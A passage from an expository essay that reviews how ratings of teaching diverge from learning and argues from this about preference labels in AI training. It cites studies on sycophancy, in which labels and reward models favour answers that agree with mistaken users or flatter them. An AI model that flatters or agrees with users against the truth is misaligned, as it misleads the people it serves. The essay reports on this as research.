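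The two studies establish that whether better-liked teaching teaches more can depend on which test is used to measure learning. Higher ratings may go with higher scores on an exam a few weeks later but lower scores the following year. The studies can't establish that better-liked teaching generally does long-term harm, because they cover only compulsory courses at two institutions. Later grades are also a noisy measure of an earlier teacher, since they depend on everything that happens to students in between. With random assignment, this noise should not favor either kind of teacher, but it makes individual estimates imprecise.

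The same distinction matters in workplace training, where an employer cares about performance months after the course. No one appears to have run the equivalent study there, randomly assigning employees to trainers and measuring their work later, so the university results are the closest available evidence on whether better-liked trainers improve employees' work more.

### Comparing methods of teaching

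Teachers differ in many ways at once, but an experiment can hold most of the course constant and change only the teaching method. Louis Deslauriers, Logan McCarty and colleagues (2019) did this in introductory physics courses at Harvard and reported the results in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*.

They randomly divided the students into two groups for two class meetings, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. At the first meeting, one group listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor explained and solved problems. The other students tried the same problems in small groups, with help, before the instructor went through the solutions. At the second meeting, the two groups swapped methods. Both groups got the same handouts and covered the same material. After each meeting, students filled in a short survey about the class and then took a multiple-choice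 test on its content. The analysis included 149 students.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. After the lecture, they agreed more strongly that they had learned a lot, that they had enjoyed the class, that the instructor was effective, and that they wished all their physics courses were taught that way. If students had voted on the method, the physics department would have kept the lecture, even though they learned less from it.

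The survey asked about learning as well as enjoyment, and asking people directly how much they learned is one natural remedy for the problems with liking ratings. In this experiment, however, students' ratings of their own learning were also higher for the teaching that taught them less. Clayson's chapter reports a related pattern across the literature, in which students who think they have learned more give higher ratings, but their perceived learning is only marginally associated with their actual learning.

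The experiment was limited because students had only one class meeting with each method, took the test immediately afterward, and were more used to lectures. They might have come to like the active classes over a whole semester. But a trainer who runs a one-day course also gets ratings from people who have just met an unfamiliar method.

In *The Impact of Learning Design on Student Behaviour, Satisfaction and Performance*, Bart Rienties and Lisette Toetenel (2016) made a much larger comparison, though not an experiment, of 151 modules taken by 111,256 students at the Open University in Britain. They recorded how much time each module's design set aside for activities such as reading and watching, writing, or communicating with other students. Students were more satisfied with modules that gave more time to reading, watching and listening. The time set aside for communication best predicted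 how many students completed and passed a module. Satisfaction was unrelated to completion and passing.

These figures can't show that adding group discussion would raise the pass rate, because modules differ in subject, difficulty and the students they attract, and the statistical controls cover only some of those differences. Pass rates are also an imperfect measure of learning. But the figures do show that a university choosing among these designs by satisfaction would have had no reason to expect more students to pass.

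Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) tested a different change, adding artificial intelligence to university courses, in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They recruited instructors of 55 classes with about 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, optimization and data analysis. Each instructor designed AI tools for the class. Some built tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, others had students interview simulated clients, and many set up assistants that helped students find course materials. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or wait at least one term.

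Li and colleagues measured learning by scores on supervised exams that students took without AI, and satisfaction by approval scores in each university's course evaluations. For both measures, they compared each class with earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor, then compared the change between the two groups of classes. This removes the effect of lasting differences between popular and unpopular teachers.

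| Outcome | Effect by class, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.29 to 0.10 |

The estimates by student were similar, at 0.32 for learning and −0.11 for satisfaction. The satisfaction figures are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their intervals include a moderate fall and a slight rise, but not a rise as large as the estimated gain in learning. A dean who looked only at the course evaluations would have concluded that the tools made no difference or did slight harm.

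The gain in learning is less certain than the sample of 7,200 students suggests. Whole classes were randomly assigned, and only 44 class-terms (one class in one term) from the experimental period entered the learning analysis. The lower end of the interval is close to zero. Li and colleagues also excluded ten class-terms because students could have used AI in the assessments. They hadn't planned this exclusion in advance, but it is easy to defend because an exam taken with AI help doesn't measure what a student can do alone.

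The students liked the tools. In a separate survey in the classes that used them, 16 times as many respondents said the AI aids had improved their educational experience as said the aids had worsened it. Only 2,019 of 4,898 students responded, and those who enjoyed the tools may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the results are useful for designing rating forms, because students approved warmly when asked about the tools, while their general rating of the course or instructor hardly moved.

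### Ranking AI tutors by preference and by learning

A second trial from 2026 is closer to how developers build reward models, because it fits experts' choices with the same formula. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study from Handshake AI, tested how well language models tutor people for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The 2,383 participants took a 27-question test in either math or verbal reasoning, and later a second test of the same length and difficulty. Between the tests, some spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, others spent an hour with an experienced human tutor on a video call, and a control group watched unrelated videos.

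Separately, 51 experienced GRE tutors judged the AI tutors' lesson plans. In each of 2,028 reviews, an expert saw a student's first test and two plans for that student, without knowing which model had written either. The expert said which plan was better on each of eight points, such as whether it put the most important concepts first and whether its practice problems were correct. Northcutt and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these preferences.

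The experts' choices separated the tutors clearly. For most pairs, the confidence intervals of their scores didn't overlap. The preferences also reflected real differences in the materials. During tutoring, students could click a button to dispute the marked answer to a practice problem, and tutors whose problems the experts preferred drew fewer disputes (a rank correlation of .77 across 11 tutors).

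Northcutt and colleagues could compare 12 of the tutors across both parts of the test. Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = .755). The experts favored Anthropic's Opus models, but while Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting had the largest average gain of the 12, the newer Opus 5 had the third smallest.

The study did not find a difference in how much the tutors taught, but it could have missed a substantial one. Each tutor's average gain has a margin of about 2.3 points either way, so the margin for the difference between two tutors is over 3 points. That is large next to the roughly 6 points that AI tutoring as a whole added over the control group. The p-value of .755 includes a correction for testing the math and verbal parts as well. The published gains and margins imply an uncorrected value of roughly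 .25, which is still no evidence of a difference but is much weaker support for the idea that the tutors taught equally well.

The experts also did not judge everything that the students experienced. They compared plans and practice problems, while the students spent their hour in a live chat. An excellent plan may do little good if the tutor explains it badly or takes half a minute to answer. Although the experts' ranking was clear, the trial did not detect a ranking in what students learned. This does not show that expert preference is useless for predicting learning.

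After the hour of tutoring and before the second test, students used a five-point scale to rate how helpful the conversation had been for their learning. Northcutt and colleagues have a rating for each of the 2,139 AI sessions in the analysis. They report the average for each tutor but no test of whether the ratings were related to the gains, so the published trial doesn't show whether students could tell how much they had learned.

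The released data cover more than 2,000 sessions, so another researcher could use them to check fairly precisely whether students who found their tutor more helpful learned more. The data are much less suited to showing whether tutors with higher average ratings taught more, because there are only 12 tutors, and a correlation across 12 has to reach about .58 to be statistically significant.

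## Why liking departs from learning

A near-zero correlation between ratings and learning needs a different explanation from a reversal. If ratings depend partly on something that doesn't affect learning, such as how confidently a teacher speaks, they will be a poor guide to learning. But for students to learn less from teaching they like more, as they did from the lecture in the Harvard physics experiment, something about the teaching has to raise liking and lower learning. Researchers have proposed causes of both kinds.

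### Smooth delivery

People who take in information easily tend to think they have learned it. Psychologists call this ease fluency. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter, Miko Wilford and two colleagues tested whether a lecturer's manner alone could produce this effect. Students watched one of two short videos that used the same script to explain why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke clearly. In the other, she hunched over a podium, stared at her notes and paused awkwardly. Students who saw the smooth version thought they had learned more and rated the instructor as more effective, but they did no better on the test.

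A video that short is very different from a course. In *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, Witherby and Carpenter (2022) had 112 students watch a 22-minute lecture on their own computers. Carpenter and colleagues (2016) had already tried the lecture in the laboratory. The words and slides were identical in both versions, and the instructor never appeared. Only her voice differed, with frequent "ums" and stumbles in the halting version. The two groups learned about the same amount, although Witherby and Carpenter had suspected that students at home would stop paying attention to the halting lecture and learn less from it. Again, those who heard the fluent version believed they had learned more. Other experiments have found the same with different topics and teachers and with longer delays before the test. A foreign accent has a similar effect,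 lowering students' opinion of the teacher but not their scores.

Some things that make a lecture easier to take in don't have this effect. In Witherby and Carpenter's second experiment, a blurry picture changed neither ratings nor scores. *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, an essay on the teaching website Improve with Metacognition, doubts that contrived laboratory effects of perceptual ease harm real studying, and recommends research on instructors instead. Serra and Magreehan studied instructor fluency in a real course in *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* (2016). Students who found their instructor fluent also reported learning more. But the same students supplied both ratings, so general goodwill toward the instructor could account for some of the link.

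The finding that fluency leaves learning unchanged has an exception. Wilford, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, later reported with Kurpad and other colleagues that a fluent lecturer can also improve test performance (*Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, 2020). In such cases students are right to prefer the more fluent lecturer, even if they overestimate the difference.

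The most famous demonstration of the power of delivery, *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behavior, and coached him to give a lively lecture full of double talk, invented words and contradictions. The 55 people who saw it, mostly educators and mental health professionals, rated it largely favorably. But the study had no ordinary lecture for comparison and didn't test what the audience learned, so it couldn't show how delivery affects either ratings or learning.

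Later experimenters varied the lecturer's expressiveness and the amount of content separately, and tested what students had learned. Reviewing this work in *Educational Seduction* (1982), Abrami, Leventhal and Perry found that expressiveness mainly affected ratings and content mainly affected test scores. When Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad (2014) showed the original film to new students and asked directly about learning, the students said they enjoyed Dr. Fox but did not believe he had taught them anything. Perhaps people can tell when a lecture has no real content, but good delivery misleads them about how well they have absorbed the content of one that does.

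Fluency alone can't easily explain the low correlations. Suppose a course's rating is the sum of how much it taught and how fluent it was, and that the two are unrelated. The correlation between rating and learning is then 1/√(1 + k), where k is the variance in ratings due to fluency divided by the variance due to learning. Uttl and colleagues found a correlation of .12 after correcting for small studies, which would require k to be about 68. No amount of fluency could make the correlation negative.

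### Effort that pays off later

A reversal is easier to explain if the work that produces learning is unpleasant or feels unproductive. The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term desirable difficulties for conditions that make practice harder or slower but improve later performance. Examples include spreading study over several days, mixing different kinds of problems, and testing oneself instead of rereading.

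Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, had people learn the styles of 12 painters from six paintings by each. Half of the painters had their works shown in a row, and the other painters' works were mixed together. The participants then tried to name the painters of new works. Most did better on the painters whose works had been mixed, but most also said that seeing a painter's works in a row had helped them at least as much. A likely reason is that seeing similar paintings in a row makes a style feel familiar, whereas a mixed sequence helps people notice how styles differ, which they need to do on the test.

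Self-testing shows the same pattern. In Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), some students read a passage four times, while others read it once and then tried three times to write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled 83% of it and the self-testers 71%. In groups tested after a week, the rereaders recalled 40% and the self-testers 61%. The rereaders had been more confident that they would remember the passage.

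It takes much less of this kind of influence to remove a correlation. Suppose clarity raises both learning and liking, while required effort raises learning and lowers liking by the same amount:

learning = clarity + effort

liking = clarity − effort

Suppose learning equals a course's clarity plus the effort it demands, and liking equals clarity minus effort. If clarity and effort are uncorrelated across courses, the correlation between learning and liking is (C − E) / (C + E), where C and E are the variances of clarity and effort. The correlation is zero when courses vary as much in effort as in clarity, and negative when they vary more in effort. Real courses are more complicated, but the example shows how ratings could be useless overall as a measure of learning even if students notice and reward clear teaching.

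However, difficulty alone doesn't improve learning. The halting lecture was harder to follow and taught no more than the fluent one. In *Similarity Matters* (2019), a meta-analysis of mixed practice, Matthias Brunmair and Tobias Richter found that mixing helped most with paintings and less with mathematics, while grouping similar items worked better for lists of words. Armstrong and Fukami go too far in *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* when they suggest that because learning is painful, people who learn more may report learning less. They draw on theories of adult development and Native American teachings about growth through conflict. If pain were generally a sign of learning, the correlations within a course should be clearly negative, but on average they aren't.

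### Practice scores

In both experiments, the method that felt better also made the material seem easier during study. Learners have little other evidence of how much they are learning. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012), in *Self-Regulated Learning*, review research showing that people judge their learning partly by their current performance. This misleads them whenever something helps them perform during practice but is absent afterward.

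AI help can do that. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, published in a scientific journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, reports an experiment by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practicing. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same language model but was given the teachers' solutions, notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

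| Compared with textbook practice | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score without help | 17% lower | no clear difference |
| How much students thought they had learned | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| How well they thought they had done on the exam | no clear difference | higher |
| How useful they found the practice | no clear difference | higher |

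Students with GPT Base most often asked it for the answer. In PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said students tend to treat such tools as "an answer machine". Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch and skipped the work that would have prepared them for the exam. They favor this explanation over the tool's mistakes because, although it was right only about half the time, the exam loss was not clearly larger on problems where it made more logical errors.

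The researchers conclude that students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less. The survey evidence for this is weaker than the exam evidence that they did learn less. Their exam loss was about 0.19 standard deviations. On a roughly comparable scale, they rated their learning 0.08 lower than the textbook group did, with a margin of error of about 0.16, so they may have sensed all of the loss or none of it. The evidence of overconfidence is clearer for GPT Tutor, whose users thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time for AI help than the textbook group was, by 2.2 and 3.7 minutes. The help probably would have raised their scores, so this willingness isn't a mistake about learning.

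Ratings of AI feedback can also conflate finishing a task with learning from it. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied an introductory programming course at Berkeley, where an AI tutor commented on programs that failed a test. Students could rate each comment, and the top mark was "helpful, all fixed". A student who had copied a correction could honestly give that mark, but one who finally understood the problem and had not yet fixed the program could not.

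In 3,869 ratings, students more often rated a comment helpful if it offered guidance, such as a hint, an explanation or an example. Niousha and colleagues estimate that guidance would raise a 50% chance of a helpful rating to about 59%. Comments that identified the mistake were less likely to be rated helpful, other things being equal. They interpret these results as a preference for being guided to the next step over merely being told what is wrong. That is plausible, but their separate measure of whether a comment made the next action clear had no significant relation to the ratings. Together, their measures explained very little of the variation in ratings.

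Students also gave better ratings when they had successfully applied the advice. The few comments that gave away the answer had the highest success rates. In the later of the two semesters, students correctly applied 79% of the advice they took from such comments, compared with 53% for other comments. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students copied the answers. They didn't measure learning, so the study shows what students approve of but not how it affects their learning.

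Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, provide some evidence against the rule that tutors should simply help less. They graded 14,637 replies that an AI assistant gave to 203 students in a university course, on a scale from no real help to a complete solution. They then tried to predict the students' scores on three exams taken without AI. Earlier grades and the kinds of request that students made explained 12% to 30% of the variation in scores. The average amount of help explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more, which was not statistically significant for any exam. On two of the three exams, students who had received more direct help did slightly better than predicted.

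This is a weak test, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. More than 95% of the replies either explained the approach or solved the problem outright, so hardly any students got a tutor that held back. Nearly all the variation was therefore between explaining and solving, and the automatic grader made most of its mistakes in telling those two apart. The study also wasn't an experiment, so students who asked for solutions may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

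Experiments give better reasons to doubt the rule. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), people who practiced math with help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. In the Turkish school, GPT Tutor raised practice scores far more than GPT Base did, and it did not lower exam scores. The work left to the student seems to matter more for learning than how much the help raises the practice score.

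### Judging one's own knowledge

Asking trainees what they know, instead of whether they liked the course, may not avoid these problems. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) combined 166 studies covering 41,237 learners, three quarters of them university students and most of the rest employees. People's ratings of their own knowledge were only moderately related to their test results, and more strongly related to how satisfied and motivated they felt. The paper therefore classifies self-assessed knowledge, along with liking ratings, as a measure of feeling.

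Part of the difference may arise because satisfaction, motivation and self-assessed knowledge are all questionnaire answers, while test results are not. The ratings still can't replace a test, because a company that relies on them can't separate a trainee's knowledge from the trainee's mood.

People can judge their own knowledge to some extent, though. An earlier review cited by Mylène Ward and colleagues found an average correlation of .39 between self-assessments and outside measures of performance, with individual studies ranging from −.05 to .82. For language skills, *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* found a correlation of .466 across 67 studies. At that level, the person who rates their language skills higher is actually more skilled in about 65 of 100 random pairs. Self-assessments track language skill far better than liking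 ratings track learning, which makes sense because people get plenty of feedback when they try to order a meal or follow a film in a foreign language.

Judging how much a particular course taught is harder, because learners have to separate it from what they already knew. Armstrong and Fukami report that Sitzmann and colleagues found self-assessments matched test results better when learners rated their current knowledge than when they rated how much they had gained. The match also improved when learners had received feedback on both their performance and the accuracy of their self-assessments. The CDC form asks about knowledge before and after a course. The "after" rating is the kind that matched test results better. The difference between the two ratings measures gain, which is closer to what a trainer wants to know, but it is probably less trustworthy.

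Researchers often overlook this problem. Armstrong and Fukami report that 43% of studies over a decade treated self-assessments as evidence of learning, although 80% of the studies that had checked such assessments for accuracy judged them inaccurate.

### Rating before use

Ratings can depart from learning even when trainees misjudge nothing. A trainee who fills in a form on the last afternoon of a course on hazardous materials hasn't yet had to store a solvent at work or found out whether the supervisor allows time for labeling. The trainee also doesn't know yet what they will forget. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, someone who accurately reported what they could remember after five minutes would have favored rereading, which was the worse method when memory was tested a week later.

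But asking later doesn't solve the problem by itself. After the test, Kornell and Bjork asked people which method had worked better, and most still got it wrong. Bastani and colleagues also surveyed students after the exam they took without the AI. Neither study showed participants how results compared across methods. A student who struggles on an exam after practicing with GPT Base knows that the exam was hard, but not that practicing with a textbook would have made it easier.

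Timing also can't fully explain the gap between liking and learning, because trainees foresee some of what will happen. They usually rate a course's usefulness before they have used anything from it, yet Alliger and colleagues found that these ratings predict transfer about as well as tests do. None of these studies isolates the effect of timing. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning trainees to rate the course either on the last day or several months later, then comparing both sets of ratings with the trainees' work.

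### Judging other unfamiliar things

Two of these explanations, fluency and timing, apply well beyond courses. A homeowner asked to rate a roof repair will probably give a higher rating to a roofer who explains the job clearly and confidently than to one who mumbles, whatever the quality of the work. The homeowner also has to give the rating before heavy rain has tested the repair. Both factors can distort people's judgment of anything they can't inspect properly, including two AI answers they are asked to choose between.

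The benefit of effort is more specific to learning. A roof doesn't keep out more water because its owner struggled with it, so owners have no reason to dislike what makes the repair work. Mistaking performance in practice for learning is also more specific to learning. It happens because the performance people can see isn't the outcome they want, whereas a homeowner wants the roof itself to perform.

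People other than trainees can also have poor self-knowledge. Only the trainee has to judge how much their own mind has changed, but both the trainee and the homeowner may lack the expertise to recognize a mistake, and may not realize that they lack it.

The same request to an AI model can raise either set of problems, depending on what the person wants from it. A programmer who asks for a bug fix may only need a working program, but a student who needs to be able to fix the next bug alone can be worse off if the model does the work.

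## The argument from trainee ratings to preference labels

The evidence from courses suggests an argument against training AI models on approval alone. It has three premises:

1. A preference label is a reaction, which people give right after reading an output and before anyone has relied on it.
2. Such reactions are weak evidence of later benefit.
3. The later benefit is what the output is for.

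If all of this is true, approval alone is a poor reward. But research on trainees shows only that reactions are weak evidence, and it covers only courses. Whether a label is just a reaction depends on how developers collect it, and whether the benefit comes later depends on what the user asked for.

### Whether a label is a mere reaction

Developers tell paid labelers what to look for. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes OpenAI's instructions to InstructGPT's labelers, which give pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Such instructions are closer to asking trainees whether a course was useful than to asking whether they liked it. Labelers can also look up a doubtful claim, and an expert may recognize a mistake without looking it up.

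Most labelers also compare two outputs instead of rating one. This helps because some people rate everything generously. People who see a text on its own may also call it good because they fail to consider better alternatives, according to *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback. Suppose that a labeler's rating of an answer is a sum:

rating = benefit + appeal + leniency

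Here appeal is whatever pleases readers without helping them, and leniency is how generous the labeler is. The labeler is equally lenient toward both answers, so leniency cancels out in a comparison:

rating of A − rating of B = (benefit of A − benefit of B) + (appeal of A − appeal of B)

An Oscar Mayer employee who had attended two programs could have said which was better, even after ticking the top box for both. Preference labels record this kind of comparison, so they avoid one weakness of course ratings. But people can still prefer the option that is more appealing to them. The Harvard physics students each attended both kinds of class, so leniency can't explain why they rated the lecture higher even though it taught them less.

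Asking about accuracy doesn't reliably remove the effect of appeal either. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in texts by language models, while a separate group gave each text an overall score by whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. The researchers also included some texts that a model had written for a different request. These were irrelevant, but there was no reason to expect more false statements in them. The crowdworkers checking for errors still marked more factual errors in these texts, apparently because a bad overall impression affected their judgment of accuracy.

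In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either cautiously or with authority, then carefully checked a sample of the texts for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more errors in the assertive texts. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts than in the models' normal ones, but the crowdworkers found more. The result resembles the lecture experiments, where a fluent speaker raised students' estimates of their learning but not their scores. Assertiveness also correlated at .68 with overall quality scores, though this may be partly because better answers sound more assertive.

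The researchers knew what they were testing, so they weren't neutral judges, but they found errors that the crowdworkers had missed. When an expert has time to check an answer, the label is closer to a test score than to a reaction rating, and the first premise fails. Most of the public evidence comes from crowdworkers and users, so it is little help in estimating how often hired experts check answers.

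### What labels favor

These texts came from 2023 models, as did the best-known evidence that labels favor agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features. Other things being equal, crowdworkers preferred answers that matched the user's views more often, and this feature was consistently among the most predictive. But no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6%, and truthful answers were also preferred more often.

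In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta returned to HH-RLHF and added two other datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put their own questions to two models and vote for an answer. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four answers. The researchers used an AI grader to judge how far each answer went along with the user and whether the user's claim was sound, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't flattery.

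| Dataset | Who chooses | Preferred answer agrees more | Preferred answer agrees less | Gap | Gap when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

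In the remaining pairs, the two answers agreed with the user equally. Excluding those pairs, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference is weak overall, and part of it is appropriate. The last column is more worrying because it shows that when users were wrong about a moral question or about other people, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by a wide margin, whereas Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one.

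Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this contrast comes partly from how each project collects its labels. An Arena voter may pick the answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator takes part in a project about values. But the datasets also contain different conversations, so the comparison can't show how much the voter's role matters.

The bias toward length and formatting, however, seems to come partly from the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as they could. People leaned slightly against the exaggerated versions, with an average correlation of −.12 between the feature and their choice. For a reward model trained on human preferences, the correlation was +.36.

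The likely explanation is in the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, labelers had picked that answer 65.5% of the time. They may have liked lists, or lists may have been more common in better answers. A reward model trained only on these choices can't easily distinguish the two, so it may give high scores to lists that add nothing. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that features such as length had only weak effects on their own in HH-RLHF, but that their interactions influenced what reward models learned.

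Reward models can also fail to fit the labels they learn from. In *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), a reward model trained on HH-RLHF still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the dataset's pairs. Some of those labels may be mistakes or near-ties. GPT-4 agreed with the human label in only 34% of the pairs the reward model ranked wrongly both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs it ranked correctly both times.

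A reward model predicts people's preferences and can get them wrong, so evidence that it favors padding isn't evidence that people do. Trainers don't have this problem, because a manager reads the actual forms. It also isn't clear that AI judges would be better than human labelers. The commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried as judges picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

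### Users' clicks

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users have no incentive to choose carefully. A company can test hired annotators with questions whose answers it knows, but it can't do this with users, who write their own questions. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

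A user's click is more like a liking rating than a trained expert's label is, because the expert has criteria to apply, time to check, and an employer who may review the work. The user gives a quick overall verdict, and nobody can tell whether it reflects the content or the manner. A thumbs-up on a single answer is even closer to a liking rating, because the user has no second answer to compare with the first.

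Unlike experts, users know what they want the answer for. Trainees likewise know what they want the training for, which may explain why their usefulness ratings predict later work about as well as tests do. But users don't have to draw on this knowledge when they click on the answer they prefer. Someone who asked for a dinner recipe might click on the more appetizing one even though they know it needs a food processor they don't own. If they were asked which recipe they would actually use, they might give a better answer, but none of these studies tested that.

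Users' knowledge of their own purposes can also mislead a reward model. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics more often than others and also tend to prefer technical answers. A reward model trained on everyone's clicks could learn to give technical answers to niche medical questions a high score, even when the person asking is a patient with a rare disease.

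Cai and Li propose a way to filter out careless clicks. The company shows users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and assumes that

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

where p is the share of people who would prefer that answer, and η is how attentive the user is, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for a perfect annotator. If p is 70%, a user with an η of .5 picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time. Over many choices, users who stay near 50% are probably not paying attention, and the company can discard their labels. This removes careless choices, but it wouldn't identify a user who reads both answers closely and picks the more flattering one, because the formula defines the right answer by what people prefer.

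### Careless mistakes and shared mistakes

Carelessness is the smaller problem, because developers pool thousands of labels, which can turn a weak signal into a strong one. Suppose each labeler has a 56% chance of picking the more helpful answer, about as often as usefulness ratings identify the better of two employees. If 101 labelers judge the same pair and err independently, the majority will be right 89% of the time.

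If most labelers pick the wrong answer because it sounds more confident, another hundred labelers will probably make the same mistake. So approval is a poor reward only if each reaction is weak evidence and people's mistakes also tend in the same direction.

University students seem to share mistakes when they rate teaching. Averaging the ratings of a whole class should remove much of the random variation between students, yet the averages still predicted exam results poorly. For AI answers, the evidence on assertiveness and on agreement with mistaken users also suggests that raters share mistakes. Even a small shared mistake may matter if developers train a model hard enough to exploit it.

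### Judging a text and judging oneself

Defenders of preference labels can reply that trainees have a harder task than labelers. A trainee has to judge a change in their own mind, while a labeler judges a text on the screen. People may be bad at the first task and good at the second.

A trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, allows a partial test of this. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) collected 246 real tasks from 16 programmers, such as bug reports and feature requests, from large projects the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for that task.

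Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Their forecasts for individual tasks were much better. Predicted and actual times had a correlation of .64 for tasks with AI and .59 for tasks without it. If times followed a bell curve, their forecasts would have put about 70 of every 100 pairs of tasks in the right order. So they could usually tell which of two tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI saved them time.

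The 19% figure comes from the times the programmers themselves recorded for each task, so poor timekeeping doesn't explain their mistake. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken the other way. They were critical of the AI's output, accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. People can judge individual outputs strictly and still overestimate how much they help overall.

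The trial partly supports the defenders of labels. People can judge some things outside themselves fairly well, and a labeler may be reliable when the task is only to say which of two programs runs. But if a label is meant to show which answer will leave the user better off, the labeler has to estimate an effect on a person, as the programmers did. Collecting the label later may not help, because the programmers gave their 20% estimate in hindsight, after spending many hours with the tools.

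The trial is small, and its participants didn't choose between two AI answers, so it tests the premise only indirectly. Its finding of a slowdown is also out of date. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

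The true gain is probably larger than these estimates. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more programmers now decline to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason.

The programmers may therefore be right by now that AI speeds them up, but their belief isn't good evidence of it, since they held it just as firmly when AI was slowing them down. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the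 gain.

A later METR pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), tried to measure the gain directly. All participants worked on the same programming task, each using one of two AI models assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two models rather than AI with no AI, but its result doesn't depend on participants' impressions of their own speed.

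### When approval is close to the goal

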